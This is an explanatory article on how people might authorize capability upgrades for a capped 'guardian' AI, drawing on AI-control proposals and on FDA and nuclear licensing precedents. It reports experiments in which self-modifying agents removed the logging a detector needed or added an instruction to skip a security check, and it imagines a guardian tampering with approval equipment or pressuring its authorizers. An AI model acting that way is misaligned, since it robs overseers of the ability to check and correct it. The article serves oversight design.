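# Human-authorized upgrades for a capability-capped guardian AI

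## What is a capability-capped guardian, and why might it need an upgrade?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI system whose task is to prevent anyone else from building an AI that could overpower it or cause a catastrophe. It is one of several proposals for getting through the period in which people learn to build machines more capable than themselves. Because a system strong enough to police the whole world is itself dangerous, some designs include a capability cap, a limit on the guardian's capability that it may not raise on its own authority. But a guardian is only useful while it can outmatch every rival, meaning any AI system or project that it might have to stop, and rivals improve. One possible solution is to let people raise the cap when the threat grows. An upgrade is an approved increase in the guardian's capability, whether through training, computing power, tools or access. The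 authorizer is the person or body that must consent to it.

Nobody has built a guardian, so arguments about one rely on essays, simple models, and evidence from related cases: human institutions, experiments on current AI systems, and the rules AI companies use to decide whether to keep developing a model.

### Two guardians on paper

The best-known sketch of a capability-capped guardian is in AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control of a very large number of robots, and preprogrammed goals. These include strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly modifying its own intelligence, a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its work, and an obligation to hand over power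 to a smarter AI within 200 years. The purpose was to gain time. Goertzel thought that technology would keep advancing, that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that stays friendly, and that a limited machine would be much easier to make. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), keeps the "mildly superhuman" system and allows for using it either to prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence permanently or to delay that growth until people understand how to make it go well.

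Goertzel's inhibition is against *rapid* modification of the Nanny's intelligence, which leaves slow growth open, and his 2011 sketch does not specify who may approve an increase of either kind. The list of goals gives humans a role in two places. The Nanny should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and it should stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its goals. Neither provision concerns its capability. Goertzel accepts that the restriction has a drawback, since the Nanny cannot make itself dramatically more intelligent, but he proposes to keep it for the 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

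One objector asked how the Nanny would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself. Goertzel replied that the Nanny is assumed to be much smarter than people, and compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This comparison assumes that the builders are unaided humans. A serious rival project would use AI for much of the work, and its tools might be only a little weaker than the guardian.

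Elsewhere in the essay, Goertzel comes close to conceding this. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that the argument applies to an AI competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have no equals unless somebody got past its defences and built one. If that is right, then once a rival catches up, the guardian can no longer stop it, and Goertzel loses one of his reasons for expecting the guardian to behave well.

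A newer proposal, Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, takes almost the opposite approach. Neyman imagines the United States and China racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), which arrives only a year or two after humans were still making most important decisions. He also assumes that developers have more or less worked out how to align AI, so they can trust it to pursue the aims they give it. The leading powers would then build a single superintelligence with the narrow job of keeping the peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state of political theory, a minimal government that protects people from violence and keeps its monopoly on force. Neyman's watchman would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and either prevent training runs that might produce a competing superintelligence or audit the result. Neyman later learned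 that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

Neyman's night watchman has no capability cap. Countries will want powerful AI of their own, and the watchman can safely allow them only AI that it can keep in check. Neyman therefore gives it the duty to improve itself, or to build stronger aligned versions of itself, so that it can allow everyone else more powerful AI. Amending the watchman's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the world's major powers, and Neyman would not name the United States or China in the rule because neither may matter in a hundred years. Growing stronger would not require that consensus, since it is already one of the watchman's duties. Goertzel does restrain the guardian's growth, but gives nobody the power to lift the restraint.

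### Why cap a guardian at all

The main reason for the cap is oversight. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues from political theory and institutional history that people can govern a more expert body only while the gap in ability stays bounded. A central bank is the model case. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but its governors still have to justify themselves to a legislature, and politicians can replace them. Weakness in one check does not spread to the others, because legislators with staff economists can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If the gap grows until the overseers can no longer make that judgement, all the checks weaken together, because each depends on it.

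Rost then examines a superintelligent authority with a narrow constitutional mandate, a human power of override and compulsory periodic reauthorization, and finds structural failures on four of six tests, even assuming the system is trying to fulfil its mandate. These safeguards limit what the system may do, not how capable it is. But if they fail because the capability gap between the system and humans is too wide, one remedy is to keep that gap narrow. A cap therefore works only if it is low enough for people to check what the guardian is doing. A Nanny as far above humans as humans are above apes is probably well above that level.

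Alexey Turchin makes much the same complaint in *First human upload as AI Nanny*. He writes that Goertzel's Nanny is still a superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to control even a mild one or stop it from improving itself. His working draft proposes a guardian of roughly human intelligence, based on a software copy of a human mind. People could raise its capability in a "measurable and reversible way" by running the copy faster or running several copies. The technology to make such a copy does not exist. Turchin also expects modest gains, since running the copy a thousand times faster would multiply its performance by only about the logarithm of a thousand, which is roughly 3 in base 10 or 7 in base e. Still, his proposal would let people raise and lower the guardian's capability, and Goertzel's sketch has no such control.

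A second reason for a cap is that a system's aims could shift each time it improves itself, and a cap limits how many times it does so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses guarantees that the United States might offer about what its AI systems will refuse to help with. Such a guarantee is worth little if the system can help build a successor that isn't bound by it. Developers already find it hard to steer AI behaviour reliably, and doing so across many generations of systems would presumably be harder.

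A simpler engineering argument for a cap is that most jobs do not need everything AI can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates three things that developers can limit: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would have plenty of autonomy and intelligence, yet it poses a negligible risk of escaping control because it can only drive. A guardian is harder to limit this way. It needs autonomy to act against a fast-moving threat, and generality because the next dangerous project could take almost any form. That leaves intelligence as the natural thing to limit, although a cap could also cover the guardian's computing power, its tools or the systems it may enter.

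David Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared Goertzel's essay on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. A commenter with the username jimrandomh replied that freezing an AI's intelligence short of superintelligence is probably a good safeguard, but only for a shorter time than Goertzel proposed, as a step in development and testing. The commenter argued that a capped AI in control of the world poses most of the same difficulties as an uncapped one, and that its values can drift even without self-modification, because the meaning of the concepts in which its goals are written changes as the world does. Others in the thread thought a safe Nanny would be even harder to build than a safe superintelligence.

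The same commenter noticed that two of the Nanny's duties conflict. It must hold back threatening technologies, but it must also hand over to a better AI, which is itself a threatening technology and would need years of research and prototypes. Carl Shulman suggested that the ban should probably cover only "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement". Someone would then have to authorize the permitted work, but nobody in the thread went on to specify who.

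### How a fixed cap fails

A cap also cannot last because rivals keep improving, as simple arithmetic shows. The guardian's margin is its capability divided by that of the strongest rival. In an example with invented numbers, the guardian's capability stays at 100, while the strongest rival's starts at 50 and doubles every 12 months. The guardian needs a margin of at least 1.5 to be sure of winning.

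| Months | Strongest rival | Margin if the guardian stays at 100 | Capability needed for a margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.0 | 75 |
| 5 | 67 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 12 | 100 | 1.0 | 150 |
| 24 | 200 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 36 | 400 | 0.25 | 600 |

The guardian loses its required margin after about five months, and its rival catches up at twelve. The time until the margin runs out is the rival's doubling time multiplied by log₂(starting margin ÷ required margin), here 12 × log₂(2 ÷ 1.5), or 4.98 months. Because of the logarithm, this time grows slowly as the starting margin increases. A guardian that begins at 400, eight times as capable as its strongest rival, keeps the required margin for 29 months. For the same reason, an upgrade that doubles the guardian's capability adds exactly one doubling time, whenever it comes.

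Twelve months may be an overestimate. The research group METR (2026) tracks the length of tasks that AI agents complete with 50 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. On its revised test suite, that length doubled about every 131 days among models released since 2023, and about every 89 days among those released since 2024. If a rival's capability doubled at those rates, the margin of 1.5 would last 54 days or 37 days. The comparison is loose, since a system that can handle tasks twice as long is not twice as strong in a conflict, but it suggests that a cap could remain useful for only weeks.

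The guardian's job is to stop rivals from growing stronger, so its need for upgrades depends partly on how much growth it misses or allows. If it saw everything and permitted nothing, the cap could stay where it is. But a state may refuse to admit the guardian, a project may hide, or published research may let everyone get more from the computers they already own. Neyman's scheme also allows some growth deliberately, since it is meant to let other countries have stronger AI.

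Treating capability as one number is a fairly severe simplification. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI abilities as "jagged" relative to human ones and predicts that the length of tasks AI can manage will differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Performance is uneven even among software tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A guardian could thus be far ahead of a rival at breaking into computers but behind it at designing pathogens, and no single ratio would describe both. Its surveillance and robots also matter, since they might let it shut down a smarter system that is still confined to one building. The margin is useful for showing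 that a growing threat must eventually reach a fixed limit, but it would be a poor way to judge when that has happened.

### Three responses

One response is to keep the cap and restrict other AI development too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the amount of computation in AI training, track AI chips, verify their use and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. *AI 2040: Plan A* would also have the two countries agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present it in a podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the proposal. Under such an agreement, the strongest rival's capabilities would grow slowly or not at all, so a capped guardian would keep its margin. But the agreement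 would then provide most of the protection, and the guardian's role would be closer to an inspector's. Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. The same advances would also reduce the guardian's margin.

Another response is to let the guardian raise its own limit, as Neyman proposes. This is the fastest method, since a rival can't get ahead while a committee deliberates, but it gives up most of the protection the cap was meant to provide. That may not matter much if developers have solved alignment, as Neyman assumes. But if they only believe they have, a guardian that sets its own limit is about the worst system in which to discover the error. Neyman seems to recognize this risk. For worlds in which people do not fully trust AI to be aligned, he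 instead suggests a conventional treaty under which the major powers build stronger systems gradually and verify one another's training.

The remaining response is to let humans raise the cap. The guardian cannot change the cap itself, but an authorizer can agree to raise it, and people have time to examine the current system before they permit a stronger one. This keeps some of Goertzel's caution and some of Neyman's ability to keep pace. It also fits the LessWrong advice better than a single 200-year freeze does, since each cap would need to last only until the next decision. However, the upgrades might themselves prompt rivals to speed up.

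As the last column of the table shows, holding the margin at 1.5 for three years takes the guardian from 100 to 600. Meanwhile, the people who approve each step stay roughly as capable as they were, apart from whatever help AI gives them. The cap is meant to keep the guardian weak enough for humans to check, but the size of each upgrade depends on what rivals can do, and rivals have no reason to stay that weak. How many times the cap can be raised before it stops serving its purpose depends on how quickly the authorizers' ability to check can grow. Neither Goertzel nor Neyman estimates this.

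## What would an upgrade procedure involve, step by step?

Nobody has written a complete procedure for raising a guardian's cap. Parts of one exist in recent research on AI systems that modify themselves, in proposals for government-run AI projects, and in the rules American regulators use to let a medical device or a nuclear reactor go beyond its original licence. Together, these parts make a cycle of about ten steps. The earlier example can illustrate one pass through the cycle. The guardian's capability is 100, the strongest rival's is 50 and doubles every 12 months, and the guardian needs a margin of 1.5.

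### One full cycle

The cycle starts with a trigger, a condition set in advance that allows someone to request an upgrade. The request has to come before the margin falls to 1.5, because by then the guardian already needs the extra capability. If the procedure takes three months from request to activation, the rival grows by a factor of 2^(3/12), or 1.19, in the meantime, so the trigger has to be a margin of 1.5 × 1.19, or 1.78. The margin falls to that level after about two months, when the rival's capability reaches 56. A six-month procedure would need a trigger of 2.12. Since the guardian's margin is only 2.0 on its first day, the request would have been due a month earlier.

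If the authorizers underestimate the rival by 20 per cent, they will read 56 when the true figure is 70, late in the sixth month and after the required margin has gone. Having several triggers is one protection against this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how a US government project could build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. The reporting thresholds would be set well below the level that halts development, to leave time to act.

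The next step is a request for a specific increase. In the example, a cap of 150 would give the guardian a margin of 2.25 in month five and last until month twelve. A cap of 200 would last until month seventeen, but the authorizers would have to judge a system twice as capable as the one they know. The request should also list what stays the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that may propose new skills but may not modify security tests or expand its own permissions. If a request bundles extra computing power with a change to the guardian's activity logs, the authorizers should send it back for that reason alone.

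The evidence would include a threat report, the guardian's own account of what rivals can do and intend to do. Whether to believe that account is a large, separate question. The evidence would also cover the guardian itself, and experiments on current systems give some reason to worry about this part. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a test of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Researchers wanted to stop it from reporting tool use that had not happened. One candidate version removed the logging that a hidden detector needed, without fixing the behaviour. Pu and colleagues recommend records that link the candidate, its inputs and outputs, the evaluator and the decision, so that a gap in any of them is noticeable.

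Someone other than the guardian's operators then has to assess the request. Hastings-Woodhouse would give this job to a risk monitoring team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint and takes no part in deciding whether to go ahead, because people who weigh downsides against benefits may bias their estimates. Automating the assessment could save time, but an automated gate can approve an upgrade that was unnecessary or unsafe (wrongful approval) or refuse one that was both needed and safe (wrongful refusal). Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automated gate can always avoid the equivalent errors of accepting a change that is no improvement and rejecting one that is.

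Their proof constructs a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on the candidate's own code. The candidate behaves badly if the answer is "accept" and well if it is "reject", so either answer is wrong. Even a randomized gate cannot keep its error rate to a third or less on every candidate. This result concerns the worst possible candidate and gives no error rate for a real gate facing ordinary ones. Guarantees are possible if the gate considers a limited number of candidates for a limited time, but they cover only the test score. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which each update raises the test score and lowers true quality. This may be the more worrying result for a guardian that goes through an upgrade cycle about every seven months, because each round of authorizers would see a higher test score than the last version's.

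Before deciding, the authorizers should compare the upgrade with other ways to keep the margin. The main alternative is to restrain the rival through inspections, limits on its chips or a negotiated pause. If such measures, applied in month two, lengthened the rival's doubling time from 12 months to 24, the margin would reach 1.5 in month eight instead of month five. The authorizers would still need an upgrade, but they would have twice as long to examine it. They are most likely to fail at this step by skipping it, especially if the guardian drafts the options and the request form doesn't include "leave the guardian alone and slow the rival".

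The decision could be a yes, a no, or consent to a smaller upgrade. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of an expert board and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in its intended setting. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that full safety cases were not yet possible for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A development project that pauses loses only time, at least if no competitor is close, but a guardian loses margin every week it pauses. A rule that seems cautious for a development project could therefore produce wrongful refusals when applied to a guardian.

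If the answer is yes, engineers build the new version separately from the one in use. Gong and colleagues recommend isolated copies and shadow execution, in which a new version works on realistic inputs without its outputs taking effect. The existing guardian may well be the best engineer available, but it could pass on its own faults. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent improves another. Poisoned practice tasks led the improving agent to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept it even after further improvement on clean tasks. Choosing among several candidates is also risky. Gong and colleagues imagine two candidates, one that takes harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and another that does so 30 per cent of the time. If the builders always pick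 the second, perhaps because it scores better on its tasks, they raise the expected rate from the average of 20 per cent to 30.

The tests should exist before the new version does. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies this rule to working software for running AI agents, so that a system proposing changes to itself can't choose the standard it has to meet. Each automatic check must also reject deliberately broken versions, because passing a check that accepts every version proves nothing. In one trial, the gated process raised a small model's accuracy from 20 to 70 per cent and rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. This evidence comes from one developer and a small system, and a guardian that could recognise a test would be much harder to examine.

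Activation would then go in stages, perhaps from 100 to 115, then 130, then 150, with new tools and access held back until the end. The system that runs can differ from the one that passed testing. Pu and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can change through its library of stored skills even when the underlying model stays fixed, so approval has to cover memory, tools and settings as well as the model. The handover is also vulnerable, because two guardians exist and a rival that knows the date could act while people are still working out which one is in charge.

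The last step is expiry or rollback, which returns the guardian to an earlier, lower cap. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a ratchet in which reverting an agent's instruction file leaves the memories it formed under the discarded instructions, so the agent may not return to its earlier behavior. Gong and colleagues add that restoring software does not undo consequences in the physical world. The guardian's rival will also have advanced. If the authorizers let the cap of 150 lapse in month eleven, the guardian returns to its old capability of 100, but the rival is now at 94, so the guardian has lost nearly all of its old lead. A rollback plan therefore needs a way to stop the rival from advancing, or at least to slow it.

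### Four ways to time the increases

The steps above assume that a trigger starts each cycle. At least three other arrangements exist, and they place quite different burdens on the authorizers.

| Design | What starts an increase | What the authorizers must do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The calendar | Forecast rivals' growth well ahead and finish each check on time | The rival speeds up or stalls |
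| Trigger | The margin falls to a set level | Measure rivals continuously and stay ready to decide | The measurement is late or somebody has manipulated it |
| Range approved in advance | A need that falls within agreed limits | Judge a family of future versions before any exists, then audit each one | A permitted type of change has an effect that nobody foresaw |
| Temporary emergency increase | A declared emergency | Decide quickly on thin evidence, then again at every renewal | Renewal becomes routine, or expiry leaves the guardian too weak |

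A fixed schedule gives the guardian the fewest chances to argue for more capability, because its threat reports don't affect the timing. But suppose the schedule doubles the cap in month 5 and every 12 months after that. If the rival's capability doubles every six months, it matches the guardian's in month 12, five months before the next increase. If the rival stalls at 50, the guardian still reaches 800 by month 29, which is 16 times the capability of anything it has to stop.

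Triggers avoid this waste, but they make each upgrade depend on how rivals are measured. If the authorizers instead approve a range of caps in advance, they can deliberate when nobody is in a hurry. In the example, approving any cap up to 200 would cover the first seventeen months, and each upgrade within that range would only need to pass the agreed tests. However, the authorizers would be approving systems that don't exist yet, based on tests designed for weaker ones.

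Temporary increases make sense for a threat that will pass, such as a single project that the guardian can find and close in a few weeks. They look the safest because they end unless someone renews them. But if a rival keeps growing more capable, each renewal is harder to refuse than the last, because the old cap protects less and less. For steady growth in rivals' capability, the most workable arrangement is probably to approve a narrow range of increases in advance, with a trigger for each step within the range and a full review for anything beyond it.

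### Keeping approval out of the guardian's hands

The 2026 literature on self-improving AI converges on two structural rules. Whoever proposes a change must not also approve it, and the approval mechanism must be kept where the system cannot alter it.

Gong and colleagues argue for the separation because it gives a system fewer opportunities to certify itself. They warn that a second evaluator may share the first one's blind spots, so appointing a separate evaluator is not enough. An agency that runs the guardian, and whose budget and standing grow with it, also counts as a proposer, so like the guardian itself, it should not approve upgrades. If the authorizers rely on AI advisers trained by the guardian or on the same data, those advisers may largely repeat the guardian's judgment.

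The other rule has a formal argument behind it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, consider an idealised program that can read and rewrite all of its own code. Such a program can rewrite any safeguard in that code, so nothing inside it can guarantee that the safeguard survives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the boundary has to lie outside the program, and they recommend a human veto, periodic outside audits, and approval equipment that is physically and administratively beyond the system's reach. They find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves. Pu and colleagues recommend something similar, based on observed cases of tampering. They would also put the power to undo a change out of the system's reach, but say the arrangement still needs testing.

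Keeping the approval system outside the code gives weaker protection against a guardian than against a laboratory model. A machine with the surveillance and robots of Goertzel's Nanny could presumably enter the building where the authorizers keep their equipment, read their messages or threaten their families. Zhang and colleagues prove that an internal safeguard can't be relied on, but not that an external one will hold. The guardian's permitted tools and access would have to exclude the approval system, and every upgrade would have to preserve that exclusion.

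Soni's system is allowed to make its own rules stricter without asking, but a human must approve any loosening. A guardian could likewise be allowed to lower its own cap but never to raise it. This needs some care, since a guardian that cut its own capability at the wrong moment, or threatened to, would put pressure on the authorizers.

### A lock that needs several keys

The authorizers need a physical means to enforce a refusal, and control of computing power is the most developed idea. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter by Anthony Aguirre, proposes AI chips that run only under licence. Each chip holds its own secret cryptographic key and can check signed messages. A licence permits a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops unless it receives a new licence. A note in the chapter adds that chips could require signatures from a minimum number of governors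 in a larger group.

In the example, seven institutions might each hold a key, with any five able to approve an upgrade. Once they agree to a cap of 150, each signs a licence that names the additional chips, the approved version of the guardian and the amount of computation. The chips check for five valid signatures before starting work. They stop when they have used the licensed amount of computation, unless five institutions sign again. Limiting the licence requirement to the additional chips would be sensible, because a disagreement among the institutions would then return the guardian to 100 instead of turning it off.

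Releasing the chips takes five of the seven keys, so no four institutions can release them by themselves, and any three can block the release. A thief would need five keys. But losing three keys would make the cap permanent unless they could be replaced, and a replacement procedure would also be open to attack.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of capability. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If a guardian's software improved at that rate, the same chips would do 2.5 times as much work after a year, more than the doubling it needs to keep up with the rival, without anyone's signature. A lock on chips therefore has to be combined with control over software changes, and it doesn't restrict new tools or access. Aguirre writes that current chips already have the hardware for a first version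 of the lock, but the proposal is meant to restrict AI developers, and a guardian that can break into computers would be much harder to restrict.

### Changes approved in advance: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to AI systems before manufacturers make them. Many medical devices now include software that improves with new data, and filing a new application for every update would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan in three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. After approval, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, but any other change is subject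 to the ordinary rules. The recommendations are not legally binding, and the FDA's 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

The developers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, followed such a plan when they updated it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the developers had to show before release that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. An equivalent plan for a guardian would hold every version to the safety targets of the first, even as its capability rose.

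Most AI devices are still authorized without such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, of which 28, or 16.7 per cent, had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA had authorized over 1,247 AI devices in all by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The agency does not normally publish unsuccessful applications, so there is no matching count of refused plans, and these figures can't show how strict the review is. Other countries may follow, as an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

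The precedent supports approving a range of changes in advance, but only changes that somebody can describe beforehand. Fibresolve does the same job before and after its update, and doctors can compare its answers with known diagnoses. A guardian's upgrade is meant to let it handle rivals that don't exist yet, so its testers have no known correct answers to compare with its own. The FDA's position on general systems is also unsettled. In August 2026 it was still asking for views on how to evaluate medical devices based on generative AI before they reach the market, and how to monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Under an approved plan, a device maker also both proposes the changes and tests them, which is a looser separation than the two rules above require.

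### More power from the same machine: nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulation has something closer to a capability cap. A US reactor's licence sets a maximum thermal power, and the operator may not exceed it without an amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC sorts power increases by size. Those under 2 per cent come from measuring the existing output more precisely. Increases of up to about 7 per cent mostly involve changes to instrument settings, and those of up to about 20 per cent need major new equipment such as turbines and pumps. The operator must show that the plant would still meet its safety requirements at the higher power, and members of the public can ask for a hearing.

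Since the 1970s the NRC has approved more than 160 of these increases, which added about 8,000 megawatts of electrical capacity, as much as eight large reactors. Formal refusals are rare, but they are a poor measure of how demanding the reviews are, because an application in trouble tends to draw further questions or be withdrawn. The Tennessee Valley Authority first applied for a large increase at its Browns Ferry plant in 2004, withdrew the application in 2014, applied again in 2015 and got approval in 2017.

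Reviewers have also missed faults in upgrades they approved. In 2001 the NRC allowed the two reactors at Quad Cities in Illinois to raise their power by almost 18 per cent. Within months of the change in 2002, the faster flow of steam had cracked the steam dryer, a large component, in one of them, and repairs did not solve the problem. The operator went back to the old power level for a time and eventually replaced the dryers. At later plants the NRC paid much closer attention to vibration. When Vermont Yankee raised its power in 2006, the operator had to stop at set levels and send data to the regulator before going higher. Quad Cities is the best practical argument for staged activation, because a careful review on paper had missed a fault that only appeared near full power.

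The reactor case is still much easier than the guardian's. The largest power increases are about 20 per cent, and a plant usually makes only one that large, whereas the guardian in the example needs 50 per cent more capability every seven months. A reactor at higher power obeys the same physics, and it has no stake in whether its operator's application succeeds. Regulators can also check a reactor against a number. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the NRC's requirement that a reactor design show an expected frequency of large-scale core meltdown below one in 10,000 years, and nobody can calculate an equivalent for a guardian. Delay also does far less harm to a power company, which loses revenue while it waits. Browns Ferry waited thirteen years. In that time the example's rival would have doubled its capability thirteen times, to about 8,000 times its starting level.

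## Who should be able to authorize an upgrade?

The seven-key lock does not specify who should hold the keys. Nobody seems to have settled this for a guardian, but people have designed decision-making bodies for the related problems of running a government AI project, enforcing a ban on superintelligence and, in 1946, controlling atomic energy. The six obvious candidates differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, how fast they can act and why anyone else would accept their decision.

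### The developer and its government

The company that built the guardian should not approve upgrades, even though it would know the most about the guardian and its chief executive could approve one quickly. The company would gain money and influence from every approval, so it counts as a proposer, and the same party should not both propose and approve. The company's board of directors is a little further from the work but has much the same interests. Foreign governments would also have little reason to accept the decision of a company they can't inspect or replace.

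A government has intelligence agencies, so it knows more about rivals, and it can act almost as fast. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent warnings that, in its first year, cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a civilian expert board for a US government AI project, with binding authority from Congress. The board would vote before anyone trained a model at a new scale or gave it access to more data, computing power or other systems. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, with no more than three from the same party. But the Department of Energy does not have to follow its recommendations.

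Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to political leaders, while accepting that the two overlap. The overlap is hard to avoid with a guardian, because an upgrade has to be needed as well as safe, and the need depends on what rivals are doing. A board of engineers would have to rely on the intelligence agencies, or on the guardian itself, for that information.

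The main problem with letting a single government authorize upgrades is that every upgrade would strengthen it against everyone else. Checks inside the government do little about this, as the two-person rule for American nuclear weapons shows. The rule requires at least two authorized people to be present with any weapon, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. In a missile control centre, two officers must confirm a launch order and turn their keys together. This protects against a rogue or confused officer, but the president can still order a launch without anyone else's consent, and the officers check only that the order is genuine. A similar rule would stop a technician from raising the guardian's cap, but it wouldn't stop a head of government.

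### Two rivals that must both agree

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which no government has adopted, would give control to two rivals, the United States and China, initially the only members of its Executive Council. Every new policy would need the consent of both, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. AI training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exemption, which either government could veto. Other countries might join the council's debates by invitation, but they would not vote. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent.

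Giving each of the two governments a veto has advantages for a guardian. Each has its own spies and scientists, and a strong motive to find faults in any request the other favours. Each could accept an upgrade because it could have blocked it. Neyman's rule that the major powers must agree before anyone amends the night watchman's duties rests on similar reasoning. But everyone else would have no such protection against an upgrade that benefited both governments at their expense.

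If the two governments disagree about a training run, the run does not go ahead, which is what the treaty is meant to ensure. But if they disagree about upgrading a guardian, its cap stays where it is while rivals improve. The strongest rival might even belong to one of the two governments, which could then veto the upgrade that would have exposed its secret project.

Scher and colleagues would still let the Director-General, who heads the technical body, change the limits on computation or research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The example's rival grows by only about 6 per cent in 30 days, so a similar rule for upgrades would let the guardian keep pace while the two governments argued. But while people can fairly easily restore an old limit on training runs after a month, they may not be able to undo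 an upgrade to the guardian.

### Councils, agencies and the public

A wider council of states would have a better claim to speak for the people who live under the guardian. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative proposal by the research organisation Forethought about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), rates a project led by the United Nations as more legitimate than one run by a group of democracies, but less feasible and more exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. Many council members would also rely on what the United States, China or the guardian told them, because few states have intelligence services that can track foreign AI projects. Thirty votes might therefore reflect only two or three independent judgements.

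A technical agency could decide faster and on better evidence. Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the classic argument for one in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would lead the world in atomic research and have the sole right to study atomic explosives, because only the best-informed body could tell dangerous work from harmless work. To meet this standard for AI, an agency would need systems as capable as any rival's. It would have to either run a potential rival itself or use the guardian for its research, and relying on the guardian would make it a poor judge of the guardian's requests.

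Qualified people may also be scarce. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. An agency's staff would probably get larger budgets if the guardian were larger, and all their authority would come from the states that appointed them.

The public has the strongest claim to decide but the least information, since much of the evidence about rivals would be secret. It is also slow to decide. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly selected people, began discussing abortion in late 2016, and the referendum took place in May 2018. In those 18 months, the rival in the example would have grown nearly threefold. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of early attempts to govern nuclear weapons, finds that public opinion could support cooperation but was also poorly informed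 and open to manipulation. A guardian with worldwide surveillance would be well placed to manipulate public opinion. The public is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as who the authorizers are and the highest cap they may ever approve.

### How many votes an upgrade should need

If no single authorizer is good enough, several could vote. Suppose each of five authorizers has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging an upgrade, good or bad, independently of the others. A three-of-five majority goes wrong when at least three of them err, which happens about 5.8 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity reduces the chance of approving a bad upgrade to 0.03 per cent, because all five would have to err. But it also blocks a good upgrade whenever any one of them errs, which happens 67 per cent of the time.

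| Votes needed | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful approval with a shared report | Wrongful refusal with a shared report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two of two | 4% | 36% | 11.1% | 28.9% |
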